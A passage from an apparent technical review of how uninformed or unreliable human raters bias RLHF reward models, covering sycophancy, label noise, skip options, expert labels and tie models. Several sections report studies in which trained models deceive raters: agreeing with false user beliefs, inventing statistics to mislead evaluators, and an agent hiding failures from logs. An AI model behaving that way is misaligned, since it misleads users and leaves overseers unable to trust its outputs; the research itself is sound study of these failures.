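B ranks above A once about 69% of the uninformed raters pick B. Below that point, more labels help. If A's true share of the vote is 53%, about 750 labels give a 95% chance that the majority favours A. Above that point, more labels do harm because they make a majority for A less likely. If A's true share is 46%, a sample of 101 votes has about a 21% chance of producing a majority for A, while a sample of 1,001 has less than a 1% chance.

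The fixes for random error also make this problem worse. Noise-corrected DPO with an assumed flip rate of 25% would lower A's share from 46% to 42%, doubling the gap in favour of the wrong answer. Weakening the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point would do even more harm. With a β of 0.1 instead of 1, the best policy's odds of giving the correct answer would be a fifth of the starting policy's.

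Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for one shared error, sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's belief even when the belief is false. If raters lean towards answers that agree with a user's mistake, the reward will too, and training then makes such answers more common. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them, so neither a shortage of data nor a weak model can explain the result.

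The lean is measured in log-odds, the same scale as the reward gap, so a few answers that almost everyone rejects can outweigh many that narrowly win. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers that agree with a user's mistake. Nine are convincing, and 55% of raters prefer each of them to the correction. The tenth is absurd, and only 1% prefer it. On average, the agreeing answers score 0.28 below the correction, and gentle training, with a β of 10, lowers the odds of agreement by about 2%. Training with a β of 1 nearly eliminates the absurd answer but makes the nine convincing ones more likely, and the odds of agreement rise by 10%. A developer who tested only gentle training would see sycophancy fall and might wrongly expect stronger training to reduce it further.

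### What raters see and what they believe

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) offers a theory of raters who see only part of what matters. In its main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees a log file, which may not show everything that happened. For a chatbot's answer about drugs, the hidden part is the pharmacology, so a lay rater can read the whole answer and still not know whether it is true.

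The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The policy has access to the full situation, but the rater sees only an observation of it.
- The same situation always produces the same observation.
- The rater forms a belief about what the observation probably means, and chooses between options by their expected value under that belief, following the Bradley-Terry formula.
- The developer has unlimited comparisons and trains as if the rater had seen everything.

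Under these assumptions, the reward model learns how good raters expect each answer to be, rather than how good it is. Raters overestimate some answers and underestimate others. Write J for the average true value of a policy's answers, V for the average value that raters expect, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average amounts by which they overestimate and underestimate. Then

V = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training maximises V. If the resulting policy is worse than the best possible one, its J is lower but its V is at least as high, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks good because raters overestimate it more, and the second overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever this kind of training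 misses the best policy.

Both failures can appear in answers to the drug question. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | True value | Value raters expect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short and hedged | 10 | 6 |
| Correct, with pages of references the user doesn't need | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 9 |

Training on these expectations favours the wrong answer, which raters overestimate by 9 points. This is deceptive inflation and, strictly, also overjustification, because raters no longer underestimate what they see. If raters become warier of confident claims and expect only 3 points from the wrong answer, training instead favours the answer with pages of references. That answer is correct, but the user has to read through material included only to reassure raters who couldn't judge the short version.

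Suspicion can prevent deceptive inflation, but it may have to be very strong. In the software example, a logged failure carries a 5-point penalty, and a hidden failure carries a slightly larger one because nobody can fix it promptly. If the penalty for a hidden failure is 6 points, training favours hiding errors unless raters think there is at least an 83% chance that a quiet log conceals a failure. But when the best choice is to stop without attempting a risky installation, overly suspicious raters may mistake the quiet log for a cover-up, and training then favours an agent that attempts the installation and logs everything.

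"Deceptive" here describes an effect on raters, so a policy can be deceptive without any intention to mislead. The theory doesn't predict how often either failure happens, because that depends on what raters believe. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow the choice formula, but they regard the formula as an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Training can sometimes avoid both failures by modelling raters' beliefs, as discussed later.

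### Convincing answers to common misconceptions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how people and a reward model respond to convincing falsehoods. They collected 266 misconceptions, roughly half from a truthfulness benchmark and a podcast about health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using estimates from Anthropic's model Claude 2 of how likely each one was to be true. The easiest level included the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the claim that the sun looks yellow from space.

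In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. A sycophantic answer argued persuasively that the user was right. A bare correction said little more than "I don't think that's right", and an explained correction gave reasons.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. In the drug example, a correct answer that just told the user to ask a pharmacist would be at a disadvantage similar to that of the bare corrections.

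Crowdworkers then chose between the sycophantic answers and the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. The researchers told them not to look anything up, to imitate raters working outside their expertise. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They probably found it hard to tell a good argument for a falsehood from one for the truth. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because they weren't the users in the conversations.

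The reward model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers with a model they had told to deceive, and had the reward model pick one. It picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have done so only about 25% of the time, when none of the answers was truthful. The reward model chose truthful answers more often when the researchers added an opening exchange in which the user asked for accuracy regardless of the user's own beliefs. So the model already had some of the information needed to identify the truth, but didn't fully use it in its ordinary scoring.

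This was a hard test because the researchers had instructed a model to write subtle deceptions and then used another reward model to select the most appealing of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. The experiment shows how people and reward models respond to skilled false arguments, but not how often such arguments appear in ordinary preference data. The researchers also caution that some of their "misconceptions" may be true.

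For ordinary prompts, they found that choosing answers with Claude 2's reward model made one kind of sycophancy more common and two kinds less common. In the summary they published with the paper, also called *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they note that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. They conclude that human judgment plays some role in sycophancy and that earlier stages of training probably contribute too.

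### Do raters generally prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters were also more likely to prefer a truthful answer.

However, agreeing with a user isn't a mistake when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from users of a public website that compares chatbots) and Community Alignment (judgments from people in five countries).

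The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

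These figures weaken the idea that raters simply like agreement. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Chatbot Arena's voters did the opposite. The lean therefore depends on the raters and on what they are judging, so a measurement from one dataset may not apply to another.

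Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate labels. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It could then reward agreement with a user who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, even if no rater ever made that mistake.

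The language model that graded these comparisons matched people's verdicts on about 92% of the 299 examples checked. It could still have mistaken a plausible false claim for a valid one, which would make some harmful agreement look appropriate.

Public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake on many factual questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average reward to the answers that endorsed the error.

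They then had a reward model pick the best of a growing number of answers to each prompt. As the number of answers grew, the picks became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured the error and less sycophantic where it favoured the correction. Stronger optimisation therefore improved the answers to most prompts but made the rest worse, and an average across all prompts could hide the decline.

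Shapira and colleagues also propose fixing this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. This might work well for misconceptions that a developer can list in advance. But if nobody on the project can answer a question, the developer wouldn't know when to apply the penalty.

### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the model that wrote the misleading answers had been instructed to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training could produce such answers without that instruction. They used two tasks whose correct results they knew. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

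The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest available tests, instead of using a learned reward. This test-based reward imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

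Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the reading model's answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the reinforcement learning.

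| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

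Actual correctness barely improved. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, the evaluators did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, averaging 558 seconds compared with 540.

Training had changed the outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which gave the error away. After training, its arguments were consistent and included more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. Programs were also harder to read after training, so evaluators relied even more on the tests they wrote, and some faulty programs passed every test.

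Wen and colleagues also tested an accurate reward in a smaller study of 160 questions per task, rewarding the models only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness rose, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose much less than it had with the inaccurate reward. On the reading task, evaluators often chose "unsure", because the reward had not encouraged persuasive explanations. On the programming task, their confidence matched the programs' correctness more closely. This comparison suggests that the inaccurate reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problems.

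In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge the main findings. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of those findings. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

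Wen and colleagues' summary of their training data lists the question, the two options and the argument as inputs to the reward model based on judgments of arguments, but it doesn't list the text itself. Without the text, a reward model can't check a quotation or detect an invented statistic, so it can score an argument only by how plausible it seems. This resembles a lay rater judging an answer about drugs, and it is unsurprising that training against such a reward produced plausible falsehoods. The weakness of this setup is that it poorly represents ordinary training in which both the raters and the reward model have the relevant material.

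The 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 points are therefore weak evidence about what standard training does. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher ratings and less reliable content. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, four kinds of misleading language became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with technically true statements). The language result concerns how answers are worded rather than what the evaluators knew, so it supports Wen and colleagues' conclusion only indirectly.

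Time pressure is also an imperfect substitute for lack of knowledge. Wen and colleagues' readers had the text in front of them and might have found the error with another half hour. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters each, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes.

### Comparing answers or correcting demonstrations

Before a language model trains on comparisons, it usually learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. If raters are unreliable, their judgments might be more useful for improving these demonstrations than for training a reward. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two uses in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*.

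In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable rater. It wrote demonstrations and chose between pairs of answers, and a larger model learned from both. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions safely. A small model's mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as the same faulty reasoning on similar problems, so they resemble shared error more than random error.

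The larger models became more accurate than the demonstrations they had imitated. DPO on the small model's comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. On the mathematics task, DPO did improve the model when it used comparisons that always favoured the better answer.

The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point helps explain the failure. With accurate comparisons, a weak penalty worked best because it let the model move far from the mistakes it had learned from the demonstrations. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model exploit the rater's errors. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model close to its original mistakes.

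Ye and colleagues' alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the other half, which it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the rater to choose between the existing demonstration and the new answer.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15% of the dataset in each round.
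5. Train a new model from scratch on the edited dataset, and repeat.

Each new model starts afresh, so it can differ greatly from the previous one without building on that model's errors. The method outperformed DPO in all four tested combinations of task and model size. Performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without asking the rater, so the comparisons were necessary.

The dataset improves only if the rater picks the better answer more than half the time. In the drug example, raters would meet this condition if 53% of their votes went to the correct answer, but not if 46% did. At 46%, refinement would tend to replace correct demonstrations with confident wrong ones. Correcting demonstrations can therefore make better use of weak judgments, but it can't help when raters choose the wrong answer more often than the right one.

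Ye and colleagues also ran a study with people. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds to choose between two answers. Over two rounds, label refinement steadily improved a model with 70 billion parameters. DPO improved the model slowly when the penalty was strong, while a weak penalty led to quick gains that then levelled off. One worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with a model's correct explanation.

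These workers seem to have judged fairly well despite the time limit. The results most resembled the simulations with poor demonstrations but accurate comparisons. The researchers suggest that everyday instructions are easy to judge even in a hurry. They recommend testing harder tasks, such as competition mathematics, and checking whether the results hold when developers train a separate reward model instead of using DPO.

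## Should raters without the knowledge guess, skip or get help?

Suppose again that 30% of raters know whether the two drugs interact, and that 95% of those who know pick the correct answer, A. Of the raters who don't know, 75% pick the confidently worded wrong answer, B. If everyone has to choose, B gets 54% of the votes and the higher reward. If everyone who doesn't know skips the pair, A gets 95% of the remaining votes, and the reward gap is 2.9 in its favour. Even if only half of the raters who don't know skip, A gets 57%, for a gap of 0.29.

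Letting raters skip works only if uninformed raters skip more often than informed ones. If both groups skipped at the same rate, B would still win 54% of the votes, and the developer would have fewer labels.

### Who says "don't know"?

Survey researchers have long disagreed about offering a "don't know" option. In *The Impact Of "No Opinion" Response Options On Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. People with the least education were the most likely to say they had no opinion. They may have had none, or the option may have spared them the effort of forming one. The researchers concluded that the option encourages people to avoid effort, because it reduced the number of usable answers without improving the rest. Many survey organisations now leave it out.

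But those surveys asked about attitudes, which people can often work out by thinking a little longer, and a lay rater can't work out whether two drugs interact that way. On factual questions, people who say "don't know" rarely seem to know the answer. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, asked people who had said "don't know" for their best guess, and the guesses were no better than chance. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites research suggesting that only about 3% of people who know a fact still answer "don't know".

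Comparing two chatbot answers differs from recalling a fact about politics, because the answers contain clues. A lay rater might reject an absurd claim without knowing much medicine, so letting raters skip could lose more partial knowledge than these surveys suggest. It could also remove judgments that are worse than chance, as in the drug example.

People who work under strict quality checks may skip too much. In *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, Brown and Pope (2021) found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, said "don't know" to questions they could have answered, while people on two other online platforms did not. Brown and Pope think experience with attention checks had taught the workers to avoid errors. Many preference raters work under similar checks, so a company that punishes mistakes may lose some informed votes.

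A labelling form that lets raters leave a pair blank, but has no "don't know" option, may capture almost none of their uncertainty. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported eight policies. Everyone could leave a question blank, but only half of the participants saw a "don't know" option. Those without it left 10 of 19,240 questions blank, or 0.05%. Those with it gave no opinion 15% of the time overall and 38.5% of the time on the estate tax. One participant complained when the option disappeared from a repeated question: "I did not change from not knowing to knowing".

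Forcing people to answer had mixed effects. Among participants who knew least about politics, those without the option not to answer split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they had the option, only 39% of those who still answered wanted to keep the tax. This is what we'd expect if people without a view picked at random. But on three of the eight policies, forcing an answer didn't move the least informed group towards an even split, perhaps because they relied on whatever came to mind. Across all participants and policies, the option changed the balance of opinion by about one percentage point, which could be chance.

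Companies can also use skips to estimate how sure the remaining raters are. Graham's *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. The share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation in average confidence among those who did answer. If 60 of 100 raters skip a pair, the other 40 are probably less sure than usual, and an expert should check the pair. But even when nobody skips a pair, all the raters may still have misjudged it.

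People also say "don't know" when they feel torn or don't understand the question. A labelling form therefore needs separate options for a tie, an unclear request and a lack of knowledge.

### Paying people to skip when they are unsure

Crowdworkers usually earn money for each task they complete, which encourages them to guess. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that encourages them to skip instead. The company hiring them hides a few questions with known answers among the rest. In an example with three hidden questions, the payment starts at 10 cents. Each correct answer to a hidden question doubles it, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A worker who answers all three correctly earns 80 cents.

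A worker who is 70% sure of an answer has a 70% chance of doubling the payment and a 30% chance of losing it, so answering multiplies the expected payment by 1.4. For a worker who is 40% sure, answering multiplies it by 0.8, so skipping pays better. The threshold is 50%. To set a different threshold T, the company multiplies the payment by 1/T for each correct answer. Answering with confidence p then multiplies the expected payment by p/T, which is more than 1 only if p is above T.

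Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule can do this while paying the minimum to workers who get every hidden question they attempt wrong. At a confidence of exactly T, a worker must expect the same from answering as from skipping:

T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = payment if skipped

Someone who skips all but one of the hidden questions, and gets that one wrong, must receive the minimum payment. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that any wrong answer must reduce the payment to the minimum, however many other answers are right. If the minimum is zero, a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

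The 10-cent example wouldn't work for preference pairs. With only two answers, a rater who is less than 50% sure of A is more than 50% sure of B, so skipping never raises the expected payment. The threshold, T, has to be higher. If T were 0.8 and the maximum were $1, the payment would start at 51 cents and rise to 64 cents, 80 cents and $1. A rater who is 60% sure would then earn more on average by skipping, because answering multiplies the expected payment by 0.75.

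A high threshold also makes skipping every question more profitable. In this example, someone who guesses at random on all three hidden questions earns 12.5 cents on average, but someone who skips everything earns 51 cents. With ten hidden questions, skipping everything would earn only 11 cents. If the rule instead added up the rewards for each question and paid 80% of the full reward for a skip, skipping everything would earn 80 cents however many questions there were.

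The rule depends on a rater's confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Even with the threshold at 80%, a lay rater who is 85% sure that the confidently worded drug answer is right should choose it. If it is wrong, the rater loses money only when the company has included a hidden test question that the same belief leads them to get wrong, and someone qualified has supplied the correct answer.

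Shah and Zhou tested their approach on nine tasks, including labelling images and recognising speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form, 35 could skip under the new payment rule, and 35 also stated their confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower cost.

Their labels were also better when combined. When the researchers took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks, the votes of workers who could skip usually had a lower error rate, often by half or more, even though these workers had supplied fewer labels. This is some evidence that a few good labels can be more useful than many poor ones. But the experiment changed the form and the payment together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also used only questions with one correct answer.

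*Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) used automatic rules instead of people to label texts. Letting rules abstain when they were uncertain raised label quality by 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points on three datasets, and the performance of models trained on those labels by 2.1 to 8.8 points. Every text still received a label because other rules covered the gaps. When a person skips a pair, it gets a label only if the company sends it to someone else.

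### Hidden tests for preference raters

A company can also use hidden questions to award a bonus without offering a skip. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* with 90 people, who chose the safer of two answers in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. The tests looked like the other pairs for 45 of the raters, while the other 45 saw obvious checks with an added instruction such as "select Response 2".

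| Type of test | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Realistic tests were better at separating accurate raters from inaccurate ones. The experiment doesn't show that the bonus made anyone more accurate, because every rater could earn it. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the results may not apply to subjects that raters don't understand.

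The theory is mostly about how much effort raters make. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes that a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. If so, paying raters to take more care would be enough to produce good labels. But a rater who doesn't know pharmacology can compare two answers about drugs very carefully and still choose the dangerous one, even when paid a bonus.

Raters adapt to tests, which makes adding questions less effective. If raters' effort were fixed, more questions would quickly make it almost certain who passed. But a rater who knows the test is precise can relax until they are only just good enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that, with the best design, the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5.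 They recommend between a few tens and a hundred questions, far more than the two in their experiment.

Choosing the tests is difficult too. Liu and colleagues want questions whose answers are certain, so they select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they checked, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence. But a reward model that has learned to score confident medical advice highly might select the drug pair and mark B as correct. The pharmacist would then lose the bonus, and the lay raters who chose B would earn it. Even when the answers are right, this method favours easy questions, which reveal little about who can judge hard ones. The researchers suggest having experts check the selection.

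### Separate questions about accuracy and style

A lay rater who can't judge the pharmacology can still say which answer is easier to read. A single choice combines these two judgments, but a form can ask for them separately. Suppose 1,000 raters with the same mix of knowledge as before use such a form. The 700 who don't know about the interaction say so, and 75% of all 1,000 think B is better written.

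| Question | A | B | Can't tell | Reward gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is better? (forced choice) | 460 | 540 | Not offered | −0.16 |
| Which answer is more accurate? | 285 | 15 | 700 | 2.94 |
| Which answer is better written? | 250 | 750 | 0 | −1.10 |

A developer with only the first row can't work out the other two. With the separate results, the developer can decide how much style should count. Style would have to count about 2.7 times as much as accuracy before B scored higher.

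Rating each answer's correctness separately also shows when both answers are wrong. If raters must choose between two dangerous answers, one still wins, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Yasunaga and colleagues asked about correctness before preference, so they could identify such pairs. They also told raters to count major omissions as errors, so a vague answer couldn't pass just because it contained nothing false.

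Raters who are asked separate questions may still not judge each quality separately. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, reported more factual errors in texts that were merely off topic. The accuracy question therefore needs a "can't tell" option. Without one, a lay rater may answer it based on style, and the same bias will appear in two sets of ratings instead of one.

Raters can also state how sure they are. In Shah and Zhou's experiment, workers chose between levels such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure", and their more confident answers were more often right. The researchers prefer a few levels to an exact percentage because people are more comfortable with coarse judgments.

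This result looks much better than that of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants could barely tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. People transcribing speech notice when a word is unclear, but a lay rater reading a fluent answer about drugs has no such warning. Raters' stated confidence may therefore be least useful on the subjects where the company needs it most.

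### What is an expert's judgment worth?

If raters skip the pairs they can't judge, someone else has to judge them. Yasunaga and colleagues needed three specialists per answer, at $250 an hour each, and kept only about 60% of the answers. If each specialist took ten minutes per answer, a usable pair would have cost about $208, and the 630 pairs in the knowledge section of their test would have cost about $131,000. At that price, a company could hardly label hundreds of thousands of pairs.

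GlobalLogic's generalist raters start at $16 an hour. At that wage, one expert judgment costs about as much as 15 lay judgments that each take the same time. Whether the lay judgments are better value depends on how often lay raters are right. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and lay raters make their mistakes independently.

| Accuracy of each lay rater | Chance that a majority of 15 is right | Better value on this pair |
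|---|---|---|
| 80% | Over 99% | Lay raters |
| 70% | 95% | About equal |
| 58% | 74% | Expert |
| 46% | 38% | Expert |

The case for using lay raters is stronger for training a reward model than for finding the right label for one particular pair. The model generalises, so one label on each of 15 similar pairs may teach it more than 15 labels on a single pair. But if lay raters are right only 46% of the time, labelling more pairs reinforces the same mistake in the model.

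It therefore makes sense to spend the expert budget on subjects where lay raters do worst. Shah and Zhou suggest using skips to find difficult questions and sending those to experts. A company also needs experts to check some of the pairs that nobody skipped, to find the subjects on which lay raters are confidently wrong.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a cheaper source of expertise, the person who asked the question. ChatGPT already shows some users two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li argue that users know their own subjects better than hired raters do, but have no incentive to choose carefully. To identify careless users, they propose taking one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often, while someone who picks each model's answers half the time is probably clicking at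 random.

This could work well for a programmer who can run both suggested programs. It is less promising for someone who asks whether two drugs are safe together, since they are asking because they don't know. If the stronger model also sounds more confident, a user who always trusts confident wording will look attentive.

### Reference answers and rubrics

An expert can help with more comparisons by writing something that other raters can use. If a pharmacist paid $250 an hour spends 15 minutes writing a reference answer, it costs $62.50. If a language model then produces 20 pairs of answers to the same question, the reference costs about $3 per pair. Lay raters don't need to know pharmacology to check whether each answer agrees with the reference.

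A rubric, or list of criteria, makes the comparison more explicit. For the drug question, a pharmacist might require an answer to say that the drugs can interact, explain that the danger depends on the dose, and advise the user to consult a pharmacist. Answer A would meet all three criteria, and answer B would meet none. Physicians wrote criteria like these for HealthBench, a test of how well language models answer health questions.

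Applying the criteria still takes judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed HealthBench judgments by physicians, and even the physicians often disagreed. Lay raters might do worse. A rubric can also miss errors that its author didn't foresee. An answer could meet all three criteria and still recommend a dangerous dose. A company could ask raters to flag any medical claim that the rubric doesn't cover for an expert to check.

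### Help from search results and AI

When no expert has written a reference, raters can look for evidence or ask an AI system to explain what is wrong with an answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* compared the two kinds of help. People who read a model's explanation judged claims faster than people who read retrieved passages, and about as accurately. But they relied too heavily on the explanation when it was wrong.

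An AI helper can be misled by a bad source. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested models on 1,000 questions, with and without hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% correctly without a hint, 98.5% with a correct hint and 86.1% with a misleading one. If a rater gives the helper an unreliable web page about the drugs, the helper may repeat the page's mistake in more convincing language. When the researchers trained a small Llama model only to resist misleading hints, it became much worse at using correct ones.

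Even a good helper can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose lay raters judge 46% of pairs correctly on their own, and an AI critic judges about 90% correctly. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, participants agreed with a model 82% of the time. If raters follow the critic at that rate and otherwise judge for themselves, their accuracy rises to 82%.

| Pairs | Raters who pick the correct answer | Reward gap in favour of the correct answer |
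|---|---|---|
| Without the critic | 46% | −0.16 |
| Critic is right | 90% | 2.2 |
| Critic is wrong | 8% | −2.4 |

On one pair in ten, the AI critic turns a nearly even split among raters into an overwhelming vote for the wrong answer. Those votes look as decisive as the votes on the other nine pairs, and the raters are unlikely to skip, because the critic has given them a reason for their choice. A company can reduce this risk by recording each rater's judgment before showing the critique. The pairs where many raters then switch to the critic's answer are the ones that depend on the critic being right.

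Another possible safeguard is showing raters arguments for both sides. In the experiment on verifying claims, some participants read a model's arguments for and against a claim. They relied less on wrong explanations, but were not significantly more accurate than people who read only the retrieved passages. Adding a model's explanation to the passages didn't help either.

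## How can a reward model represent an unsure judgment?

Raters who can call a tie or grade their preference produce labels that the two-outcome Bradley-Terry model can't predict. Researchers have extended the model to include a third outcome for ties, graded labels such as "slightly better", and rewards that cover a range instead of a single number. These methods can use judgments that a developer might otherwise discard. But they treat a rater's hesitation as a sign that two answers are close or that people disagree about them, when a lay rater may be hesitating because they don't know whether two drugs interact.

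### Adding an outcome for ties

Two models from statistics, published in 1967 and 1970, give ties a probability of their own. Write d for the reward gap, r(A) − r(B). In the Rao-Kupper model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + θ · e^(−d))

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + θ · e^d)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) · P(A over B) · P(B over A)

Chen and colleagues explain that Rao and Kupper were thinking of judges whose senses can't detect small differences. A judge perceives the difference in quality between two answers with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than ln θ. When θ is 1, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. When θ is 3, two equally good answers tie half the time.

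The Davidson model has a different starting point. It requires the ratio of wins to losses to stay at e^d however many ties there are:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν · e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · e^(−d/2) · P(A over B)

For B over A, d has the opposite sign. The parameter ν is the ratio of ties to clear choices when the answers are equally good, so when ν is 1, they again tie half the time.

The choice of model affects what a developer loses by ignoring ties. Suppose the true gap is 1.

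| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Gap if ties are dropped | Gap if ties are split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, θ = 3 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties is harmless under the Davidson model but exaggerates the gap under Rao-Kupper. Splitting them evenly shrinks the gap under both, and a forced choice has the same effect if raters who see a tie pick at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the size of this effect for the Rao-Kupper model:

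learned gap = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) · e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ · e^(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d. When θ is 3 and the true gap is 1, the term is −0.23, which gives the learned gap of 0.77 in the table. Its absolute value can't exceed ln((1 + θ²) / 2θ), which is 0.51 when θ is 3.

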